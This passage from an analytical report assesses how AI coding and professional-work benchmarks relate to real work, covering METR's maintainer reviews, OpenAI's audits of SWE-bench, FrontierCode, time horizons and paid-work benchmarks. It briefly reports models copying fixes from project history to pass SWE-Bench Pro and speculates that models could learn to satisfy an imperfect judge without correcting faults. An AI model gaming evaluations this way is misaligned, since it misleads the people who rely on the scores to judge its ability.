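The agents had one attempt and got no comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. The human patches were finished versions that the projects had already accepted, so the 68% doesn't measure how often maintainers would accept a person's first draft.

In the August study, METR used a basic agent and spent only a few hours on its instructions, mainly on how to test and submit its work. METR thinks that project-specific instructions with good examples could close much of the gap. The two projects are also mature and have strict standards, and a team building a prototype might merge code that their maintainers would reject.

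These replies are most convincing for faults of style and documentation. A team can tell an agent to use the project's helper functions, and an automatic formatter can fix the layout. It is harder to write an instruction that prevents an agent from misunderstanding the issue or breaking a distant part of the program, because neither the agent nor the user knows in advance where the mistake will be. Review comments could help with those faults once somebody has found them.

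For a team that always reviews and returns patches, the total time people spend on a patch is therefore a better measure than the share of patches that are mergeable at once. That total includes instructions, review and repairs until the patch is good enough. METR suggests an experiment to compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

Developers may also be able to train the faults away. If a language model can reliably judge documentation and code quality, developers can reward models for those qualities as well as for passing tests, and the gap between test results and expert grades might be temporary. But if the judge overlooks some faults, the same problem would recur, because models would learn to score well with the judge without correcting those faults.

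### Tests that reject correct work

In its studies, METR mainly looked for false passes. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked mostly for tests that reject correct patches. Its engineers judged whether each task's tests were fair, without regrading every patch. Of the 138 difficult tasks they examined, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests for functions that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

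When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, it tried to keep out faulty tasks by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates before selecting the 500. Human checks also failed to keep faulty tasks out of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement in February. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three points at which people intervened, including a check that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing the benchmark in July.

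In OpenAI's July audit, an automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Such faults are easy to overlook because a false pass produces no error message. The filter may also have missed some of these faults, and neither group reviewed the 445 tasks it left unmarked.

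Strict review by maintainers would not catch every false pass either. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. A maintainer would probably accept a copied patch, since it is the project's own fix, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a new ticket.

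OpenAI's findings seem to conflict with METR's, but much of the difference comes from how each chose its sample. When METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 issues, they found that the tests had rejected valid patches for only one issue, or 3.7%. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures. METR took its patches from a pilot and a later check, and didn't select them at random or focus on tasks with suspicious tests.

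OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject correct work, while METR counted patches that failed the tests but that maintainers would merge. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. If seven of the 27 issues had unfair tests, and maintainers accepted patches for those issues as often as they accepted patches that passed the tests, about 39% of the time, they would accept patches for fewer than three issues on average. Finding only one would not be surprising.

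One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, but even that rate would not close the gap in METR's main result. About 42% of the patches failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of those, the corrected merge rate would rise from 33% to about 45%, still below the 58% of patches that passed.

But the balance can change as models improve. Stronger models solve most of the sound tasks, so broken tasks account for a larger share of their remaining failures. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in about 16% of tasks. When it was published, the best score was 80.9%, which left 19.1% of tasks unsolved. False failures could therefore have accounted for most of the best model's remaining failures, even if maintainers would also have rejected many of the patches that passed.

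### FrontierCode

Maintainers' time is too expensive to give every new model a review like METR's. Instead, maintainers can write down their standards once, and programs and language models can then apply them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition built this way. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust and which agents do well on them.

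More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some of the grading criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be mergeable, and the others are weighted signs of quality. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Several of the criteria address faults that ordinary tests miss or cause:

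- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, unrepaired code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the problem.
- Limits on which files an agent may change, and by how much, penalise unnecessary edits.
- A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording in the agent's patch, so that a correct solution doesn't fail merely for calling a function something else.
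- Another language model judges readability and similar qualities against written instructions.

To check the criteria, each task's author tried to get a bad patch accepted and a good but unusual one rejected.

One task shows how strict the grading can be. The agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero, although a colleague might have asked only for a small correction.

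At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores aren't merge rates, because a mergeable patch can lose points for minor faults. The share of patches that clear every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score.

The scores also can't be compared with SWE-bench scores to measure the effect of the grader, because FrontierCode has different tasks and shorter descriptions, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, as well as stricter grading. To isolate that effect, Lu and colleagues would have to score the same patches once with only the tests of behaviour and once with all the blockers, and they don't report doing this.

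FrontierCode's instructions include each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, yet the best model still scored well below 100%. This is some evidence against the argument that agents fail review because nobody tells them the rules. General guidelines don't seem to be enough on difficult tasks, though the models might have done worse without them.

Lu and colleagues' claim about accuracy is harder to assess. They report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro in the rate of false positives (incorrect patches that pass), but elsewhere in the announcement they apply the 81% to all misclassifications and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". They don't explain who decided which patches were really correct. Outsiders can't easily check, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes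 a revised version, is labelled "Not enough info", and the results Epoch AI shows come from Cognition's own leaderboard.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) added larger tasks, more projects and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, for example whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug in a neighbouring part of the code. It covers much more recent models than METR's study. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1. Weaker models lost more. Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the highest and lowest of these four scores therefore grew from 10.4 to 27.8 percentage points, although the change in tasks may have contributed as much as the stricter criteria.

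It isn't clear how a score of 45.5% compares with human work. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project originally merged, partly because reviewers found overlooked problems in the original. Some of those merged patches might therefore fail a blocker. METR could correct for strict reviewers because it knew they accepted 68% of merged human patches. Scoring the original patches with FrontierCode's criteria would provide a similar baseline.

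## Comparisons of tidy tasks, messy tasks and different domains

Regrading experiments keep the tasks fixed and change the grader. To find out how much the tasks themselves matter, researchers can group them by a feature that seems to distinguish benchmarks from real work, such as unclear instructions, and compare how well models do on each group.

Researchers can compare tidy and messy tasks on both the level of success and its rate of growth. Suppose that in one year success rises from 50% to 70% on tidy tasks and from 20% to 40% on messy ones. A company shouldn't expect 70% success on its messy work, but a forecaster could still use progress on tidy tasks to predict progress on messy ones. If success on messy tasks had risen only to 22%, the forecaster couldn't use tidy tasks that way.

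### How METR fits a time horizon

Most of the evidence comes from METR, which uses time horizons to measure the level and growth of AI performance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 were mostly software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were research-engineering tasks of eight hours each.

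METR first measured how long each task takes people. It timed skilled professionals and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one attempt of an hour and another of four hours give a length of two hours. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted the curve

*p* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length and σ(*x*) is again 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages roughly 0.6 on METR's tasks, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would have these chances:

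| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The same agent would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

Finally, METR plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks for the newer models, found a similar long-run figure of 196 days. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled faster, roughly every four months.

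An agent with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on one-hour tasks overall, but its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must make some of these tasks much harder for the agent than others.

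### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues suspected that messiness was part of the answer. They listed 16 features that they expected to be more common in real work and to cause trouble for agents. The features include scoring criteria that the instructions don't fully state, irreversible mistakes, limited resources, an environment that changes while the agent works, opponents that exploit weaknesses, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. A task gets one point for each feature it has.

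The tasks of a minute or longer scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each additional point on the messiness score lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. But on tasks of less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

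Equal gains in percentage points don't necessarily mean equal growth in ability, though. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, going from 5% to 45% takes about 4.6 doublings of the horizon, but going from 45% to 85% takes only 3.2. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes this objection more broadly. If benchmark scores only rank models, they don't measure how much better one model is than another, so we can't use them to tell whether two abilities are growing at the same rate.

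The estimated penalty for messiness is also uncertain. Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they seemed to trouble the models of the time, so the estimate may be too high and a poor guide to later models. In one experiment, the researchers made the task of finding a fact in a collection of documents messier by scrambling the file names and removing the name of the relevant report from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report name given in the question, found nothing because the document used a slightly different name, and guessed. It searched more widely when the question was vaguer.

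A more basic limitation is that a program scored the tasks in both halves, so reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards could have improved performance on both. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as it has in programming and mathematics. METR's comparison can't test this because neither half contains work that only a person can judge.

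### Working without context

METR also tried agents on real issues from one of its own codebases, which nobody had selected for automatic scoring. The maintainers fixed the issues as part of their normal work, outside contractors attempted some of them, and maintainers graded the results. Four issues have times for both groups:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
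| File-not-found error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 |
| Reweighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 |
| Part of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 1 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. They were skilled, but they didn't know the project or some of its tools and methods. One had to ask the meaning of bootstrapping, a common statistical technique.

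The agents, by contrast, knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. None of the three models completed the issue about comments in about 30 attempts. If the issue counts as a five-minute task, this is surprising, because o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes and METR's curve would give it about an 85% chance of success. If the issue counts as a 93-minute task, the chance is about 32%, and failure is much less surprising.

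Time horizons therefore fit a newcomer's work better than an experienced colleague's. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the ratios from these issues held for a software team, a ticket that takes one of its developers ten minutes would count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours. A manager who compared the developer's ten minutes with the published horizon would be far too optimistic about a model's chance of completing the ticket.

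Four issues are too few to give a reliable conversion rate, and one contractor's solution needed changes before anyone could merge it. The experiment also didn't test whether written notes about the codebase would have helped the agents.

### Horizons in other domains

Software is only one kind of work, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Some of them publish only an overall score. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated which horizon would produce that score, given the lengths of the tasks. The results cover models from 2025 and earlier:

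| Domain | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but agents did much worse when they had to operate a computer through its screen. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of them, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best systems then completed a little over 40%.

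A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would be about two years behind software, which matches METR's own estimate. The cause may have been narrow, since OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. One missing skill can therefore keep an agent from using its other abilities, and improving that skill might raise the horizon quickly. METR notes that clicking might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's structure as text.

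The comparison supports exponential growth outside software, but mostly in domains where developers already had benchmarks. It includes nothing like management or nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. For many of the benchmarks, METR also had only estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

For some sets of tasks, a time horizon isn't meaningful. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder, because the answer may still depend on only a few moments. When METR ran a smaller model on another benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video, even the length of those parts had little or no effect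 on success.

Price didn't work as a substitute for length either. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs with real prices, which should roughly reflect how much work each job needs. Yet o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, one of the main researchers at METR wrote that he still didn't know why. The result casts some doubt on the method, because the jobs seem similar to the software tasks on which length does predict success. METR recommends reporting the plain success rate for such benchmarks.

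### The dispute over the messy half

*Against the METR graph*, an article by Witkin in the online publication Transformer, argues that METR emphasised the wrong result. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making this the headline result, because METR itself describes messiness as a difference between its tasks and real work.

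He is right that the level matters, and a reader who sees only the rising curve could miss it. But the 30% figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness, because messier tasks also tend to be longer. On messy tasks of less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points, so it must have reached at least about 40%. Even the messier half of the tasks is fairly tidy compared with METR's own example of a research paper. For workplace tasks, a 30% forecast could therefore be too low for short ones and too high for very messy ones.

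Witkin also objects to how METR measured human completion times. METR had about three successful attempts per task, recruited many of the participants through its staff's professional network, and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. He takes the slow contractors in METR's internal experiment as further proof that the times are inflated. Separately, he found that about a third of the task families he could check had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

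The usual reply is that a uniform error in the task times changes the conclusions very little. If every task really takes a tenth of the time METR recorded, every horizon is ten times too long, but the doubling time is the same. Witkin answers that the errors may not be uniform. Suppose specialists would need half the recorded time for a one-minute task but only a tenth of it for an eight-hour task. The range from one minute to eight hours, which is 8.9 doublings, would shrink to 30 seconds to 48 minutes, which is 6.6 doublings. A doubling time of seven months would become about nine and a half months.

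METR's contractors may have made growth look too fast, but the little evidence available suggests the opposite. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The contractors took an average of 33 minutes on tasks estimated at about 4 minutes, but 132 minutes on tasks estimated at about 120. If contractors' times are too long mainly on short tasks, correcting them would widen the range of task lengths and shorten the doubling time. When METR used the annotators' times for the whole benchmark, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on METR's own tasks. Six tasks are too few to settle the matter.

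Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in these times to the calculation. This widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test with the public data whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could still distort the trend.

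In the comments on the article at Transformer, one reader cited METR's comparison across domains as evidence that the trend isn't limited to one set of tasks. Witkin replied that the other benchmarks have similar flaws and that developers train models for all of them. That does make their agreement weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. But Witkin's claim that the graph shouldn't change anyone's views at all is too strong, because errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time. A more serious doubt is whether a trend on tidy tasks also holds for real work.

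### When a lower level is only a delay

If horizons for messy work are shorter by a constant factor *g*, and both kinds of horizon double at the same rate, then messy work is behind by log₂(*g*) doublings:

| Gap in level | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 47 months |

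Even a very large gap in time horizon would take only a few years to close. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose horizon was about eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). At the past rate of one doubling every 218 days, closing that gap would take 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, whereas doubling the time per doubling would add 4.8 years.

The argument depends on horizons continuing to grow. If horizons on tidy tasks stopped growing at 167 hours and remained ten times longer than those on messy tasks, horizons on messy tasks would stay at about 17 hours.

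It also needs a realistic value for *g*, which can be estimated only roughly from the messiness scores. Near a success rate of 50%, losing 8 percentage points is equivalent to losing about half a doubling. Moving from the average task, with a score of 3.2, to a research paper with a score of 9 would then shorten the horizon by about 3 doublings, or a factor of about 9. Moving to a paper with a score of 15 would shorten it by more than 6 doublings, or a factor of about 80. If horizons double every seven months, the delay is about two years for the first paper and nearly four for the second. But METR had no tasks with scores above 8, so both estimates assume that messiness has the same effect outside the range where anyone has measured it.

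The assumption of equal growth is the most important. Suppose the horizon is two hours on tidy tasks and 12 minutes on messy work. If both double every four months, messy work will reach a 167-hour horizon 13 months after tidy tasks do. If the messy horizon instead doubles every eight months, the delay is more than four years, and the gap between the two horizons keeps growing. METR acknowledged in its study of domains that it didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate.

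In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that progress is slower on real work than on benchmarks. He reports that between June and October 2026, the time horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If that continued, the lag between benchmarks and real work would grow. However, four months at one company is a short record, and Naam compares it with extrapolations rather than with METR's measurements of the same models.

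Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. They found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if messiness adds a fixed amount of difficulty, it will shorten the horizon by a much larger factor between 2 and 30 minutes than outside that range. A gap that METR measured with weaker models may therefore not apply to stronger ones.

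### Tasks longer than 16 hours

To measure a horizon well, METR needs many tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. It had too few long tasks of this kind for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

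*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer set of tasks, which METR released in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the set adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

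People judged whether the work in the evaluation-design task was useful, so the task tests something that the earlier comparison of messy and tidy halves couldn't. The result is evidence that models perform worse on such work. To compare growth rates, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models, and a task on which every design fails can't show growth until some model produces a useful design.

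## Benchmarks built from paid work and how much of work they cover

Most of METR's tasks involve software or research, while most people work in other fields. Since 2025, several organisations have built benchmarks from the kinds of work professionals do for pay, such as contract reviews, financial models and product designs. The best systems' results range from near parity with professionals to success on a few per cent of tasks. Interpreting these results requires knowing which kinds of work each benchmark covers and what it counts as a success.

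### Matching tasks to occupations

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They drew up lists of 23 job families (such as management and legal work) and 41 skills (such as getting information and working with computers) from O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. GPT-5 then read each task's instructions and chose every job family and skill that the task involved.

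The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them nearly alike. To save money, Wang and colleagues labelled tasks from each large benchmark in small batches until further batches added hardly any new categories, so their results come from 10,288 tasks. In a manual check of 90 tasks, two annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

Computing and mathematics, mostly programming, dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of US employment. Some other fields are highly digital but barely tested. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital but that only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve it. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly, with much of the testing devoted to getting information and working with computers and very little to interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

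Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers favour work that is easy to specify and check. They acknowledge that one argument for emphasising programming is that software can do work in many other fields. An agent that programs well might therefore help an accountant, but a programming benchmark wouldn't show whether the agent can identify which accounting rule applies.

Larger benchmarks don't necessarily cover more:

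| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| GAIA | 466 | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 together | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work so well because OpenAI chose its tasks by occupation. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages from them. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. The public set has five tasks from each occupation, so every new occupation can add new categories. In contrast, WebShop's tasks are all shopping requests, so the ten-thousandth adds almost nothing to its coverage.

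GDPval also has an advantage in this comparison, because its makers planned its tasks using O*NET, which Wang and colleagues also used to measure coverage. A different list of categories gives a different result. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, divided digital work into 55 fields and found that GDPval covered 16 (29%). Their own benchmark covers all 55, but they designed it around that list.

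### What a coverage figure leaves out

Wang and colleagues count a category as covered if at least one task falls into it, so a benchmark with lower coverage can match the actual mix of work more closely. Suppose work consists of five fields of equal size. A benchmark with 96 programming tasks and one task from each of the other four fields has 100% coverage, but 76% of its weight would have to move to other fields to match the mix of work. A benchmark with 25 tasks from each of four fields has 80% coverage, but only 20% of its weight would have to move.

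GDPval avoids the worst of this problem by giving each occupation the same number of tasks, but occupations differ greatly in size. An evaluator could reweight the results by employment or wages, though five tasks per occupation are too few to measure performance in any one of them precisely. If each task were either won or lost and the true success rate were 50%, the 95% margin of error for one occupation would be about 44 percentage points.

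The tasks in a covered field may also be much simpler than the work they represent. Wang and colleagues broke agents' recorded runs into steps and found that, outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer. A benchmark could cover legal work with a request to find one clause in a contract, a small part of what a lawyer does.

### Five benchmarks of paid work

For GDPval, professionals turned their past work into requests, often with reference files. Other professionals compare a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

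*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them for clients. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Reviewers therefore compare the AI's work as a whole with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

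*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated projects rather than work commissioned by clients. Bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out projects for five to ten days, sending emails and producing spreadsheets and slides as they would for a customer. This produced 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files. In one task, the agent calculates a company's price-earnings ratio using the share price from a valuation model and earnings from the annual accounts. A language model checks the answer against each criterion in a rubric.

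Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a similar benchmark with even more material to search. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. The nearly 2,000 source files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict one another.

For Agents' Last Exam, experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tasks that a program can score. The agent works on a virtual machine with the profession's software installed. Language models help score a minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, mostly by answering narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

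| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Grading | What counts as success | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' past work | Experts, without labels | At least as good as a human expert's work | 47.6% at launch in 2025; 84.9% later, self-reported |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly completed freelance projects | Trained reviewers | Acceptable to a client and as good as the freelancer's work | 2.5% in October 2025; 16.1% in July 2026 |
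| APEX-Agents | Simulated professional projects | Language model with a rubric | Every criterion met | 24.0% in January 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | Simulated company projects | Rubric, plus comparisons between models | Every criterion met | 3% in June 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects | Mostly programs | Full marks | 24.0% in 2026 |

The later GDPval figure is the least certain because it comes from LLM Stats' *GDPval-MM*, which lists it as the developer's reported result for GPT-5.5 and has no verified results for the benchmark. The highest score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard is 79.9% on the 220 public tasks. Epoch AI notes that GDPval's public leaderboard has one measure that counts only wins and another that also counts ties, so such figures may not measure the same thing.

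AA-Briefcase's main ranking uses Elo ratings, which combine the rubric results with comparisons between models. In December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with a rating of 1,811. That rating doesn't measure how many tasks the model completes without a fault, so it can't be compared with the 3% from June.

Newer scores on APEX-Agents are also not directly comparable with the public leaderboard if they come from a different set-up. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), the leaderboard uses the models' maximum reasoning effort and the latest version of the simulated software.

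### Why one model gets such different scores

The same model can score very differently on different benchmarks, so differences between models don't explain the range of results. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and passed 18.3% of the tasks in APEX-Agents. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that it scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5, a later model, passed 22.0% of Agents' Last Exam, completed 16.1% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and met every criterion on 3% of AA-Briefcase.

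GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's, and both supply the files the job needs. Much of the gap between their results probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include many 3D models, drawings, videos and sound recordings. The freelance projects are also longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with 5 hours in GDPval's public set. Within GDPval, models do worse on longer tasks.

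A likely reason GPT-5 did worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval is that GDPval puts the full context into the prompt, whereas in APEX-Agents the agent has to find the relevant facts among the files. Task length can't explain the difference, because APEX-Agents tasks take professionals less than two hours on average.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length. They removed details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Coding agents in *RealSWE* also did worse when the requests were as short as real ones.

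AA-Briefcase provides similar evidence. For each criterion, Artificial Analysis identified the fewest files a model would need to read to meet it. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Criteria that draw on many files may also be harder in other ways, so the difficulty of searching may not explain the whole difference.

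### What "near parity" means

GDPval's win rate counts slightly weaker work and dangerous mistakes equally as losses. A rate near 50% doesn't mean that a model can do half of a professional's job, or that the other half of its work is useless. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis, making up about 3% of all ratings. A manager might tolerate many slightly weaker reports but not a few dangerous ones.

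The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat layouts also helped models win even when the content was no better. In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 won overall and was strongest on appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its files, mainly for formatting errors, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients do care about formatting, so this isn't simply a flaw in the grading, but a company that needs correct figures more than attractive slides might prefer GPT-5 despite its lower score.

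Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a given win rate would save. Suppose a professional asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time for review, *H* the time a person needs for the task and *w* the win rate. On GDPval's public tasks, *H* averages 404 minutes and *R* averages 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a *w* of 0.39, so the total is about 360 minutes. A win rate of 39% therefore saves only about 11% of the professional's time.

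If review time stays the same, a model as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would make the professional slower. At a win rate of 85%, the total time would fall to about 174 minutes, most of it spent on review.

These estimates are too pessimistic when the professional can fix the model's work instead of starting over. The formula also leaves out the consequences of serious errors that a reviewer misses, which makes the estimates too optimistic when such errors occur.

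### When one missed criterion fails the whole task

APEX-Agents and AA-Briefcase both report the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion. This rule can turn a high success rate on individual criteria into a very low score. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting them all is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

The number of criteria matters as much as the model's reliability:

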